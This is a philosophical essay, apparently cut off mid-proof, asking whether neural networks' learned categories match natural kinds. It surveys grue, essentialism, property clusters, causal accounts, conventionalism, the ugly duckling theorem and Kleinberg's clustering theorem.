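# Do AI concepts track real kinds in nature or only useful groupings?

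## What it means to carve nature at its joints

A natural kind is a grouping that reflects the structure of the world and not only the interests of whoever does the grouping. Standard examples are the chemical elements, such as gold, and the particles of physics. Biological species were once the leading example, but philosophers now dispute whether they are natural kinds. "Footwear under $100", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Kinds*, is clearly not one, because the grouping only reflects a shopper's budget.

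Artificial neural networks, the systems behind image recognition and chatbots, also sort things into categories. They learn these categories from examples, without anyone defining the boundaries, and different networks often sort in similar ways. They may have found divisions that exist independently of any classifier, or they may agree because they learned from similar data, for similar purposes and by similar methods, and the categories are only useful groupings.

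The word "natural" can mislead here because it describes the grouping, not the things in it. Matthew Slater and Andrea Borghini illustrate this in *Lessons from the Scientific Butchery* with examples from the philosopher Joseph LaPorte. Technetium is a synthetic element, but it is as good a natural kind as iron. Few philosophers would count mud, dust or shrubs as natural kinds, though all of them occur in nature.

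### Plato's butcher

The image of joints comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, quoted here in Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation. Looking back over two speeches about love, Socrates admires two procedures in them. One is to bring scattered things together into a single class. The other is to divide again by classes, "where the natural joints are", without breaking any part as a bad carver would. His example is madness, which both speeches treated as one thing and then divided, much as a body has a left and a right side. One speech kept dividing the left side until it reached a kind of love that deserved blame, and the other divided the right side and found a kind that was divine. Because both kinds are called "love", anyone who sorted by the word would have missed the division.

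Plato's image of carving nature at its joints presupposes that the animal has joints before the butcher arrives. Slater and Borghini set beside it a Taoist story about a butcher whose knife never needs sharpening because he cuts through the natural openings. Unlike Plato's passage, the story gives bad carving a consequence, since cutting through bone blunts the knife. If every way of sorting things worked equally well, talk of joints would be pointless, so something has to go wrong when scientists sort things badly. The usual answer is that their predictions fail.

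### Why induction needs categories

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. A chemist who finds that one piece of gold dissolves in mercury at room temperature can expect the same of any other piece. Philosophers call categories like "gold" and "emerald" projectible, because what someone learns from some members can reliably be expected of others. The category "animals born on a Tuesday" has a sharp boundary but is not projectible. A vet who finds a heart murmur in a cat born on a Tuesday has learned nothing about a horse born on a Tuesday.

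Muhammad Ali Khalidi, a philosopher of science, draws a similar contrast in *Natural Kinds* (2024). Categories like "water" and "dog" correspond to clusters of properties, while "round and green things" includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, which have nothing else in common. Scientists have used poor categories like this too. In *Naturalizing Kinds*, Khalidi recounts John Stuart Mill's complaint about Linnaeus, who classified plants by the number of stamens and pistils in their flowers. The system was easy to apply, but plants with the same count seldom shared much else, so there was little to say about them as a group.

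Projectibility is therefore evidence that a category is natural, but it is not conclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Kinds* (2008) holds that natural kinds must support induction, but that other groupings may support it too. A prior difficulty is explaining what makes a category projectible.

### Emeralds, green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how hard that is. His argument, with 2050 as the date, goes like this.

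1. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green.
2. A generalisation gains support from each of its observed instances, so these stones support "all emeralds are green".
3. Call a thing grue if someone examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2050 and it is blue.
4. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and the examination took place before 2050. So every one of them is also grue, and by the rule in step 2 the same stones support "all emeralds are grue".
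5. But if all emeralds are grue, then an emerald that a miner digs up and examines for the first time in 2051 will be blue.

In this example, where no stone changes colour, the same evidence and the same rule of inference yield two predictions that cannot both be true. Nobody takes the prediction about blue emeralds seriously, and the puzzle is to explain why.

Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words one starts with. Suppose "bleen" applies to things that are examined before 2050 and are blue, and to things that are not examined before 2050 and are green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could then use a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen".

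Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. He favored "green" because people have repeatedly used it in successful predictions, and nobody has used "grue" that way. This seems right as a description of how people choose between the two words, but it bases the difference on the history of a language rather than on anything about emeralds. A community that had always spoken of grue would have the same record of success up to 2050, because the two words apply to exactly the same stones until then.

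W. V. Quine tried to explain in terms of similarity why some categories are projectible and others are not. Two green emeralds are more alike than a green emerald and a blue one that are both grue, and he held that a category is projectible when its members are alike in this way, that is, when they form a kind. He admitted that similarity is no clearer a notion than kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we can measure similarity by counting shared properties only if there are fewer properties than sets, because any two things, such as a pebble and a prime minister, belong together to any number of sets.

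Quine offered a history in place of a definition. Evolving Thoughts, in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), reproduces the central passage. People are born with a sense of similarity that is part of their animal inheritance, and where it fits the regularities of nature, it is presumably a product of natural selection. Creatures that grouped berries or predators badly made bad predictions and left fewer descendants. The inborn sense changes as a person grows up, and theoretical science later replaces it with other standards. Colour is Quine's best example. "Color is king in our innate quality space", he wrote in a line that Khalidi quotes, yet it counts for very little in physics. Chemistry compares samples by their molecules, and biology compares organisms by how recently they shared an ancestor or, better, by their genes. Quine expected each science to eventually define its own precise relation and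 drop the general notions of similarity and kind altogether.

Khalidi accepts most of this but rejects the last step. If a mature chemistry groups samples by their molecules, and those groups support predictions and explanations, they have everything we could ask of natural kinds, and there is no reason to stop calling them that. This correction seems fair. Quine's answer has a deeper limit, because natural selection can only have worked on the past. It gives us some reason to trust our sense of similarity about things that affected our ancestors' survival, but much less reason to trust it about quarks or economies. It also could not have weeded out a creature with grue-like standards, because that creature would have behaved just like the rest of us so far.

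### How a network comes to have something like a concept

A neural network faces the same problem as Goodman's observer of emeralds, but with many more examples. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Timo Freiesleben, 2023) describes how such a network works. It consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. A network that tells photographs of huskies from photographs of wolves, for example, takes in the colour values of the pixels and produces a score for "husky" and a score for "wolf".

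At the start the weights are more or less random and so are the scores. Training consists of showing the network a labelled photograph, measuring how wrong its scores are, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After a very large number of such steps the network labels most photographs correctly. (Language models train in the same way, except that the "label" is the next piece of a text.) At no stage does anyone tell the network what a husky is. If every mistake counts the same, the best possible classifier is the one that gives each photograph *x* its most probable label:

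*best label for x* = the *y* that makes P(*Y* = *y* | *X* = *x*) largest.

Training pushes the network towards this rule, which includes nothing about nature's joints. Anything in the photographs that makes the right label more probable is worth using.

Each layer between the pixels and the scores turns the photograph into a list of numbers, called a vector. This vector is the network's representation of the photograph, though it may not be *about* huskies in the way a thought is. A list of two numbers fixes a point on a map, and a list of a thousand numbers fixes a point in a thousand-dimensional space, where distance can be measured as it is on the map. Training the network to separate the labels at the last layer tends to move the points for huskies closer together and farther from the points for wolves. The category boundary is the surface where the two scores are equal, and the network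 labels a new photograph according to which side its point is on.

A feature is a property of the input that a network detects and uses, such as an edge, a pointed ear or a patch of white. Freiesleben holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active when instances of the concept appear, and if removing or altering it damages the predictions that depend on the concept. A unit that responds to ears but whose removal changes nothing therefore does not represent ears. Freiesleben found only weak evidence that single units meet both conditions for human concepts, but he left open the possibility that a network spreads a concept over many units. He thought networks probably learn some concepts that people have and some that people do not.

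Neural networks face the grue problem too. They often have more weights than there are examples to learn from, so infinitely many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly but give different results on other inputs. The network's design, starting weights and training method determine which of these settings it ends up with. Engineers call such influences inductive biases. They play roughly the same role as the inborn sense of similarity in Quine's animals, but natural selection hasn't shaped them.

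Suppose that most wolves in the training photographs stand in snow and most huskies do not. A network trained on these photographs may learn to detect snow, as Freiesleben notes. It will then score well on similar photographs but mislabel a husky in snow as a wolf. This error results from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on.

### Four questions that people run together

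When someone says that a network has "found the real categories", the claim may answer any of these:

- Do models agree with one another?
- Do they agree with people?
- Do their categories match divisions that exist independently of any mind or model?
- Do the categories hold up on new data?

Models can agree with one another but not with people. Freiesleben cites work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues indicating that image classifiers pick up textures that people don't use but that predict the right label. Two networks that rely on the same textures could sort photographs into identical groups, and a person might have no idea what the photographs in each group had in common.

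A network's agreement with people does not settle whether a division exists in nature. A network trained on jewellers' labels might classify every stone as the jewellers do, with all the jade in one group. But "jade" names two distinct minerals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so the network and the jewellers would both be wrong if they took jade to be one kind of mineral. Agreement is better evidence when neither side learned the grouping from the other. The biologist Ernst Mayr observed that people in the mountains of New Guinea recognised exactly the same species as western scientists, and he took this as strong evidence that species are real. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg replied, as Slater and Borghini report, that even agreement across cultures might reflect a way of seeing that all humans share. A network trained on human labels gives weaker evidence than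 Mayr's, because the labels already contain people's groupings.

A category can also match a real division in nature and still fail on new data. Suppose that species are natural kinds, and that a network had learned to recognise the peppered moth from pale specimens. It would have correctly separated those specimens from other species. But when soot darkened the trees of industrial England, dark peppered moths became common, and the network would have missed them even though the boundary between species had not changed.

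A category that people made can also support predictions about members not yet observed. Whether someone is married depends on a society's conventions, yet Khalidi observes that in many societies unmarried men differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment. Success on new data therefore does not by itself show that a division is independent of minds.

Philosophical positions differ on whether natural groupings are independent of the people who classify. Natural-kind realism is the view that some facts about which groupings are natural do not depend on any mind. Conventionalism is the view that which groupings count as correct depends on the choices, purposes or practices of those who classify. Pluralism is the view that a single domain admits several equally legitimate classifications. For example, a biologist may sort the same organisms by ancestry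 for one purpose and by diet for another.

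## Natural-kind realism: essences, property clusters and causes

Most people who think gold is a natural kind would say it was one before there were any people. Realists about natural kinds agree, but they need to state the idea more precisely, because a philosopher can call gold a natural kind and still hold that its being one depends partly on us.

In *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, Franklin-Hall keeps the usual definition of realism, which is that some facts about which kinds are natural do not depend on any mind. She adds a way to check whether a theory meets this definition. Particles that exist only because physicists built a collider can still form a natural kind, provided that what makes the kind natural does not depend on anything about the physicists.

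Every theory of natural kinds has a central claim of the form "the natural kinds are ...", and Franklin-Hall applies two tests to it:

- **Content independence.** Whatever fills the blank must not involve us. "The groups that it helps us to distinguish" fails, because it refers to our purposes.
- **Status independence.** The claim must not be true because of us. Suppose the blank contains "groups whose members share properties that a common cause keeps together". People do not appear in that phrase. But if it is the right way to fill the blank only because human beings tend to call such groups natural, then human habits help to make gold a natural kind, and the theory is anti-realist after all.

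A theory's central claim isn't enough to tell whether it passes the status test. It helps to imagine a universe with the same stars, rocks and particles as ours but people with different interests or abilities. Realists hold that the natural kinds outside human affairs would be exactly the same there, while anti-realists hold that they could differ, even in physics. In Franklin-Hall's example, those people are so clever that our classification of particles would let any of them build a terrible weapon. If natural kinds are whatever best serves our practical aims, a different classification would be the natural one in that world.

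Realists need not believe in essences or in a single correct classification. They disagree about what a kind is, and gold and tigers illustrate the differences. Gold is about as uniform as a kind can be, while tigers vary. Some are albino, some lose a leg, and the species evolves.

### Essences

Essentialists hold that each natural kind has an essence, a property or set of properties that all its members have and nothing else has. In the traditional version, the essence explains the members' other shared properties and is intrinsic, meaning that a thing has it regardless of its relations to other things.

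Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam revived this view in the 1970s, largely through thought experiments in which a substance's hidden structure determines what it is. Kripke asked what we would say if the yellow colour of gold turned out to be an optical illusion. We would conclude that gold exists but is not yellow. By contrast, a metal that looked like gold but lacked atomic number 79 would not be gold. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but is "XYZ" instead of H2O. Intuitively, that liquid isn't water, because its chemical make-up is different.

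These intuitions are strong, but they prove less than they seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Nathan Salmon's objection that getting from "this sample of water is H2O" to "water is necessarily H2O" requires an already essentialist premise, that being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure. Intuitions about when we would apply the word "gold" are also facts about us, so they leave a gap in the argument for status independence.

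Brian Ellis defends essences on other grounds, as part of a general theory of laws. He argues that things behave as they do because of what they are, so the essences of kinds explain the laws of nature. Ellis also requires sharp boundaries between kinds, because if one kind shaded into the next, we would have to draw the line ourselves. For example, a chlorine nucleus has 17 protons and an argon nucleus has 18, with nothing in between.

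Gold fits these standards well, but tigers do not. Biologists find no stretch of DNA that all members of a species have and all other organisms lack, and if they found one, evolution could remove it without ending the species. Intrinsic likeness isn't enough to make something a member of a species either. An animal exactly like a cat that had evolved on a distant planet would belong to a different lineage, so it would not be a cat.

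Ellis accepts this result and confines natural kinds to physics and chemistry. Other essentialists give species a historical essence, such as descent from a particular ancestor. Descent may tell us which animals belong to a species, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it doesn't explain why they are alike, which was the main purpose of an essence. Siberian huskies and Border collies share an ancestor, yet huskies are suited to the cold and collies cope well with heat. Essentialism can therefore account for gold but not for kinds in general.

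### Natural properties

David Lewis started from properties instead of kinds. For any collection of things, however arbitrary, there is a property of belonging to it, and Lewis called properties in this broad sense abundant. Only a few properties are sparse, or natural, and things that share one of these are really alike. The perfectly natural properties, perhaps mass and charge, are the minimum needed to describe the world completely. Other properties are more natural the shorter their definitions are in terms of the perfectly natural ones.

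This offers a way out of Goodman's puzzle about green and grue. The perfectly natural properties supply a vocabulary that no speaker chose, and "green" should have a shorter definition in it than "grue". Theodore Sider extended the idea beyond properties to every element of a fundamental description, including logical expressions such as "there is". He treats this structure as basic and independent of human language and thought, so his view passes both of Franklin-Hall's tests.

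Gold again counts as natural, since its definition, "made of atoms with 79 protons", is short. A definition of "tiger" in terms of mass, charge and position would be astronomically long. Many pointless groupings have much shorter definitions. For example, "things that have a mass of either 3 or 11 kilograms" is more natural than "tiger" if naturalness is measured by length of definition. Lewis's defenders could instead measure a property's naturalness by how many other properties occur with it, but then this clustering is what makes tigers a kind. Even a perfectly natural property need not mark out a kind, since objects with a mass of exactly one kilogram have little else in common.

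### Clusters, with and without a mechanism

Richard Boyd's theory starts from the variation among members of a kind. It treats a kind as a homeostatic property cluster, a set of properties that often occur together because some mechanism keeps them together, as the body keeps its temperature steady. Stripes, a certain size and a meat diet go together in tigers because tigers interbreed, develop in similar ways and face similar pressures from natural selection. No single property is necessary, so an albino tiger is still a tiger.

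Whether Boyd's theory is realist depends on which of his claims we treat as central. If natural kinds are such clusters, the theory may pass both tests. But Boyd also describes kinds as the categories that bring our practices of inference into line with the causal structure of the world. Franklin-Hall reads this version as anti-realist, because on this version people with different practices would have had different natural kinds.

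Gold is a poor fit for the theory. Its nucleus causes its other properties, but it doesn't correct them when they drift, as a thermostat would. Boyd could reply that his account is only meant for sciences like biology. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that the mechanism causes trouble even there:

- A mechanism is not enough. The thermostat in Slater's guest room is a perfect example of a homeostatic mechanism, but if the wiring is unreliable, the guests will still be cold.
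- It is hard to say when two mechanisms are the same. Liver cells in two people belong to one kind, supposedly because the same kind of mechanism maintains them. So we need to know what makes mechanisms members of one kind, which was the original question. The philosopher Carl Craver, who raised this problem, also argues that human perspectives help to decide where one mechanism ends and the next begins.
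- A kind can do without one. Suppose that birds with short beaks and birds with long beaks both do better than those in between. Selection is then pulling the species apart, but slowly enough for an ecologist to rely on its shared properties for years.

Slater's solution is to keep the stability and drop the mechanism. He compares a kind to a clique of five friends. Anyone who spots three of them at the mall can bet that the other two are around. More exactly, if *F* is a cluster of properties and *F*₁, *F*₂, *F*₃ and so on are smaller groups of properties taken from it, then *F* is stable in this sense when, for many of these groups,

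if *x* has *F*ᵢ, then *x* probably has *F*,

where having *F* means having a good many of its properties. These links must also hold up if circumstances change in relevant ways. For instance, it is a historical accident that people of entirely Native American descent have blood type O or A. A warmer winter twelve thousand years ago might have made it false. An emergency doctor can still rely on it, because nothing that could happen in the hospital would alter it.

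Gold and tigers both qualify easily, gold as a tight cluster and tigers as a loose one. But which changes count as "relevant" depends on the aims of a science, so a group may be a natural kind for ecology and not for evolutionary biology. Slater admits that the account has "distinctly non-realist features". A realist can still accept part of the account, because even if we choose which changes matter, we don't decide whether a cluster would survive them.

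### Causes

Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, also drops Boyd's mechanism but still defines kinds by causal relations. On his account, a kind has a few core properties that together cause many others. If we draw properties as points and causal links as arrows, a natural kind is a point, or a small group of points, with many arrows leading out.

On this account, an atom must have 79 protons to be gold, but many of gold's properties also depend on its mass number, the count of protons and neutrons together. Only a narrow range of mass numbers gives a nucleus that lasts. These core properties cause others, such as the atom's radius and the energy needed to remove an electron. A single gold atom has no melting point, but very many together, under suitable conditions, produce gold's melting point of 1337 kelvin and its density of 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre.

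On this view, naturalness comes in degrees, depending on how many effects a kind's core properties have and how reliably they produce them. The core properties of gold have many effects, while those of electrons have fewer but produce them almost without exception. Some groupings are not natural kinds at all. Khalidi imagines a factory making identical, useless widgets on a billionaire's whim. The widgets share many properties, but only because a blueprint lists them, and the combination has no further effects.

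Khalidi's account has to be extended to cover species such as tigers, because the members of a species are united mainly by a shared history, and so by common causes rather than common effects. This strains the account, since all the furniture ruined by one flood also shares a causal history but isn't a natural kind. Khalidi can answer that tigers' history, unlike the furniture's, has given them many properties in common, which have effects of their own. This answer is weakest for species whose males and females look and behave very differently, because little besides descent unites their members.

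Lemeire (2020), in *The causal structure of natural kinds*, grants that Slater's clusters are enough for prediction but insists on causes because clusters are not enough for explanation. If someone asks why a material will not turn into a gas, "because it's a polymer" is informative, since only one feature of polymers, their long chains of repeating units, could be responsible. But suppose that within major depression either low mood or feelings of guilt can cause suicidal thoughts. Then we could not tell from the diagnosis which of them caused a particular patient's thoughts, even if every patient had exactly the same symptoms.

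Khalidi's theory is therefore the best general realist account of those considered here. It covers gold, covers tigers with some difficulty, and does not mention our interests. But it must still meet the requirement of status independence, and no further facts about gold or tigers could show that it does.

### What a learning system would have to find

A network that uses measurements to sort metal samples into gold and everything else succeeds in a weak sense if its groups are right. People met this standard for thousands of years without knowing about protons. Kripke's view allows for this, since people can use a word competently without knowing the essence of the kind it names. A stricter standard requires the network to sort by whatever makes gold a kind, and the accounts differ on what that is.

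Essentialists require the network to detect a kind's microstructure, or something that tracks it in every case. A network that relied on surface colour and density would mistake a gold-plated tungsten bar for gold, because the two metals have almost the same density, however well it had done on ordinary samples. Lewis and Sider would similarly require a boundary with a short description in fundamental terms. Neither standard helps much in judging a network that recognises tigers.

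Slater's standard is easier to meet and easier to test. The network has found a kind if it can predict the rest of a sample's properties from several of them, and keep doing so under the changes that matter. Boyd would add that the boundary should fall where the mechanism stops working. Slater mentions two species of fruit fly, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, that biologists at first took to be physically identical. A network trained on photographs might well group them together. By Boyd's standard it would have missed a boundary, because the two species do not interbreed.

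By Khalidi's standard the network must also get the causes right. It should register that atomic structure produces the colour and the melting point, and that painting a sample grey would leave the melting point alone. Observed samples do not settle this by themselves. The probability of finding two properties *A* and *B* together can be written in two ways,

P(*A*, *B*) = P(*A*) · P(*B* | *A*) = P(*B*) · P(*A* | *B*),

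and both are correct whether *A* causes *B*, *B* causes *A*, or something else causes both. A network could therefore match the statistics perfectly and be wrong about what would happen if someone intervened. It would need experiments, or assumptions about how causes work.

Lemeire argues that sorting things into kinds also requires causal knowledge. Suppose a kind's core property causes a second property, which causes a third and a fourth. If a sample has the third and fourth but lacks the second, we should be less confident that it has the core property. Slater's clusters don't allow for missing properties. The objection is fair against Slater but weaker against networks, which can learn from examples how much a missing property matters without learning what causes what.

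### The coordination challenge

Even if gold and tigers are natural kinds in the realist's sense, we would still need to explain how anyone found this out. Franklin-Hall argues that realists have no good explanation.

1. Which kinds are natural does not depend on us in any way.
2. We learn which kinds are natural from the categories of the mature sciences.
3. This works only if those categories roughly line up with the natural kinds.
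4. The categories depend partly on what scientists want to predict and explain. With other priorities, scientists would have had other categories.
5. Nothing we know of steers those priorities towards the natural kinds.
6. So if our categories do line up with the natural kinds, we have been lucky.

The evidence for step 4 comes from science. Ecologists sort animals into predators and prey, while evolutionary biologists sort the same animals by descent. The philosopher of chemistry Robin Hendry suggests that if early chemists had cared more about the speed of reactions, they might have defined the elements by atomic weight as well as atomic number. Scientists who cared only about how materials behave in a centrifuge might have sorted them by density and put gold next to tungsten.

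Franklin-Hall asks realists only to explain how, if realism is true, the match between our categories and real kinds could be more than a coincidence. They don't have to refute the sceptic or prove that our categories are right. Franklin-Hall considers three attempts at such an explanation.

Franklin-Hall disputes the claim that scientists with the wrong priorities would predict and explain badly, and so would eventually change them. Imagine two scientists. One wants to account for every detail of every individual and so puts each thing in its own class. The other cares only about the coarsest patterns and ignores distinctions that we find important. Both may fully achieve their aims, so neither has any reason to change priorities.

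Perhaps the same features of the universe determine both which kinds are natural and what scientists care about, which would explain why the two match. But our priorities come from a mix of curiosity, practical need and perception, and Franklin-Hall sees no independent reason to believe that the deep structure of the universe shapes these so that we end up with the right categories.

We could define natural kinds first and then apply the definition, instead of reading the kinds off current science, but philosophers' priorities influence which definition they accept. Those who are sure that biology has natural kinds will reject strict essences and favour something like Boyd's clusters. We would then need to explain why their definition matches the truth, too.

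The challenge is strongest against realists who think there is only one correct set of kinds. Franklin-Hall's definition also allows for realists who accept many correct sets. They can say that predators and species are both natural kinds, and that our priorities only determine which we notice. This removes much of the luck, and Khalidi's causal requirement still excludes the billionaire's widgets. But these realists still have to explain why causal connections, rather than sharp boundaries or short definitions, make a kind natural. If the answer is that we value explanation and prediction, the theory fails the test of status independence. Franklin-Hall prefers to give up realism and identifies natural kinds with categories that would serve a wide range of possible inquirers.

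### From scientists to trained models

The argument is about scientists, but most of it also applies to trained models, and step 4 is easier to establish for them. We can only imagine a chemistry with different priorities, but an engineer can change a network's training objective and train it again. A network trained on animal photographs labelled by species will learn different categories from one trained on the same photographs labelled by diet.

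The argument from success is no stronger for networks than for scientists. A low error shows that a network meets the objective it was trained on. Franklin-Hall's two scientists are imaginary, but engineers could build one network that recognises individual tigers by their stripes and another that tells animals from vehicles. Both could be almost perfect, and neither would need the category "tiger".

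A model's categories resemble ours partly because models learn from labels that people chose and text that people wrote. This common cause does not connect either set of categories to kinds that are independent of minds, as realists need it to. Searching a network for its "natural" categories with a mathematical measure does not help either, because the researcher has to choose the measure and defend that choice, just as a philosopher has to defend a definition.

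The challenge is somewhat weaker when the network's objective is broad. A network that only has to predict colour can group gold with fool's gold. If it must also predict density, melting point, conductivity and reactions with acids, far fewer groupings will work, and those that remain are likely to be clusters of the kind Slater describes. The match between the network's categories and the structure of its data is then less accidental. People still chose what to measure, but the categories don't depend on a single narrow interest.

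The challenge also does not refute claims about clusters and causes. Franklin-Hall takes no position on whether the world's causal order is independent of minds, and grants the realist, for the sake of argument, that some properties are privileged independently of us. New samples and experiments can therefore show whether an engineer is right that a network has found a stable cluster or learned what gives a metal its melting point. The claim that the network has found a natural kind in the realist's sense is stronger, and low training error is not evidence for the additional part.

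## Conventionalism: similarity and purpose decide the groups

If success in prediction cannot show that a category matches a mind-independent kind, one response is to stop looking for the match, as conventionalists do. They hold that all kinds are what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls conventional, meaning that we, not nature, fix their boundaries. Very few conventionalists think that any grouping is as good as any other. Even people who deny that natural kinds exist grant that some categories work better than others, as Khalidi notes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, but they disagree with realists about why.

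### From Locke's ideas to the purposes of inquiry

John Locke held that people sort things by nominal essences, the abstract ideas that define each sort. If one person's idea of gold is "yellow, heavy and malleable" and another's adds "dissolves in aqua regia", the second may reject a sample that the first accepts, and both apply their own ideas correctly. In *Conceptual spaces*, Scholz and Vosgerau (2025) connect nominal essences with modern theories on which naturalness depends on the mind. But Locke did not think that people invent their ideas freely. Franklin-Hall counts him among the first to stress that properties come in clusters.

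In the simplest form of conventionalism, the choice of categories is arbitrary. Franklin-Hall compares a change of categories on this view to a country's decision to drive on the other side of the road, since neither is an improvement. This is hard to believe about medicine. Doctors once thought that childlessness caused delusions, insomnia and shortness of breath in women, and some concluded that hysteria was a natural kind of disease. Dropping that category corrected a mistake. Conventionalists can agree if they accept that some categories serve people's purposes better than others. The doctors were wrong about what caused these symptoms, and a category based on false beliefs serves nobody well.

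Most conventionalists therefore appeal to purposes. Li (2022), in *Clustering Nature at Its Joints*, imagines a "Periodic Table of Doorknobs", which sorts the elements by whether doorknobs contain them. Door manufacturers could use it, but it wouldn't help anyone predict the properties of undiscovered elements, as Mendeleev did with his table. These conventionalists can explain the difference without mentioning joints in nature, because the periodic table serves far more of chemists' purposes.

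Philip Kitcher's version of conventionalism is the best known. He holds that concepts have no higher standard to meet than the purposes of inquiry, which "are set, not by nature, but by us" (quoted in Franklin-Hall). One development of the view includes practical purposes as well as intellectual ones, but counts only those a community would endorse after informed democratic discussion. On this account, natural kinds exist, but they would have been different if the community had wanted different things.

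Nelson Goodman, the inventor of "grue", spoke of "relevant" rather than "natural" kinds. Ian Hacking also rejected the notion of a natural kind, and Franklin-Hall calls both of them nihilists about natural kinds. Kitcher, by contrast, thinks a category can be a natural kind because it is useful to us.

Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About ‘Natural Kinds’*, wants to drop the label for a different reason. Brigandt accepts that the world contains real divisions, but so many that human aims have to determine which ones matter and exactly where to draw a boundary. Some of these aims are ethical or political. When psychiatrists decide how broadly to define a personality disorder, for example, the interests of the people they diagnose are relevant. Calling the disorder a natural kind hides this and suggests that nobody is responsible for the boundary.

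Brigandt also cites David Ludwig, who argues that once we know a kind is a node in a causal network and not a homeostatic cluster, we learn nothing more by asking whether it is natural. This seems right as advice to scientists, but it doesn't rule out realism, because we can still ask, without using the word "natural", whether the causal network would exist without us.

### Three ceiling fans and a geranium

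Franklin-Hall uses the name "simple pragmatism" for the view that natural kinds are whatever categories best serve our aims. She imagines people whose only aim is to pick out the members of a group made up of three ceiling fans and a particular geranium. For these people, simple pragmatism yields exactly two natural kinds, that group and everything else in the universe. Atoms and tigers would still exist, but "atom" and "tiger" would no longer count as natural kinds.

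A pragmatist could rightly object that this aim is very odd, since these people want only to have the category. A rule against such aims would exclude the geranium example. But Franklin-Hall has a second case, in which people care about animals only as far as the dietary laws of Leviticus divide them into pure and impure. These people want the category for the sake of something else, and the result is almost as strange.

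Counting only epistemic aims, such as prediction and explanation, works better because it excludes both strange cases, but the natural kinds still depend on what scientists happen to be curious about. Animals of different species that live in the same place can have more similar tooth wear than members of one species that live apart, so if biologists studied only tooth wear, their natural kinds would cut across species. To avoid this, Franklin-Hall requires a natural kind to serve us and also most inquirers whose aims and abilities differ somewhat from ours. "Neuron" qualifies because snails and seals both have neurons, which contribute to so many kinds of behaviour that scientists with quite different interests would all need the category. Constellations don't qualify, because sailors could have steered equally well by other ones. Someone still has to decide how different these other inquirers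 may be, and Franklin-Hall accepts that we set the limit ourselves.

Goodman and Hacking can dismiss the geranium as an objection, since it is harmless to say that the group is relevant to people who want it. But they should admit that no purpose could make the group projectible. When one of the fans breaks, we learn nothing about the geranium. Our purposes determine which groupings we use, but not what we can predict from them.

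### Why any two things are equally alike

Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, from 1969, shows that even in easy cases we cannot ignore purposes and just put like with like, if likeness is the number of properties two things share and every property counts the same.

Given *n* objects, a predicate is anything that is true or false of each object. Two predicates that are true of the same objects count as one.

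1. To specify a predicate, we decide for each object whether the predicate is true of it. That is *n* decisions with two options each, so there are 2ⁿ predicates.
2. Now pick any two objects and count the predicates that are true of both. Two of the decisions are already made, and the other *n* − 2 are free, so there are 2ⁿ⁻² such predicates.
3. This number depends on how many objects there are, but not on which two we picked. Every pair therefore shares equally many predicates.

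Let A and B be swans and C a duckling. There are 2³ = 8 predicates, one for each possible set of these birds, including the empty set. Exactly two are true of both swans, the one true of only A and B and the one true of all three birds. Each swan also shares exactly two predicates with the duckling. By this count, the swans are no more similar to each other than either is to the duckling.

Which properties look proper depends on which ones we start with. This is a problem for the natural objection that "is either A or C", unlike "is white", is not a proper property. Suppose A is white and hatched first, B is white and hatched later, and C is grey and hatched later. If we compare the birds only by "white" and "hatched first", A and B match in colour, B and C match in order of hatching, and A and C match in neither. Now call a bird "mell" if it is both white and first-hatched, or neither. A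 and C are mell, and B is not. For someone who starts with "white" and "mell", A and C match in being mell, and B and C match in neither property. "Mell" is a compound of our words, but for this person "hatched first" is the compound ("both white and mell, or neither white nor mell"), just as "green" is for speakers of "grue" and "bleen". In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) proved a general theorem that covers both "grue" and the ugly duckling.

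We escape the result only by giving some predicates more weight. If *w*(*P*) is the weight of predicate *P*, we can define

similarity of *x* and *y* = the sum of *w*(*P*) over every *P* that is true of both.

Swans A and B are then more alike than A and C exactly when the predicate true of only A and B outweighs the predicate true of only A and C.

The theorem leaves open where the weights come from. Conventionalists say that we supply them, through our interests or our inborn sense of similarity. David Lewis could say that nature supplies them, because only the sparse properties count. *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022) lists a sparse conception of properties among the ways to avoid the absurd conclusion. Another way is to deny that resemblance depends on the number of shared properties. So the theorem refutes only the view that resemblance can sort things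 without any ranking of properties.

### What Kleinberg's theorem rules out

Suppose we have agreed on the weights and can say how far apart any two things are. The groups still don't follow automatically. Computer scientists call the task of grouping unlabelled points clustering, and there are many algorithms for it, which often give different results. In 2002 Kleinberg, in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered every possible method that takes the distances between points and returns a division of the points into groups. He asked whether any method could meet three conditions:

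- **Scale invariance.** If we multiply every distance by the same positive number, the groups stay the same. It should not matter whether we measure in miles or kilometres.
- **Richness.** For every possible division of the points, there are some distances that would lead the method to return it.
- **Consistency.** If we move points in the same group closer together, or move points in different groups farther apart, the groups stay the same.

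No method meets all three. With two points, scale invariance already conflicts with richness. There is only one distance, and rescaling can turn it into any other, so a scale-invariant method must either always join the points or always separate them, but richness requires it to join them at some distances and separate them at others.

Houses on a map can illustrate the case of larger numbers of points. The houses form villages, and the villages lie in valleys. Suppose a method is scale-invariant and consistent, and can return both the division into valleys and the finer division into villages.

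1. Because the method is consistent, each division has two thresholds, a lower and an upper. Whenever all distances within groups are below the lower one and all distances between groups are above the upper one, the method must return that division.
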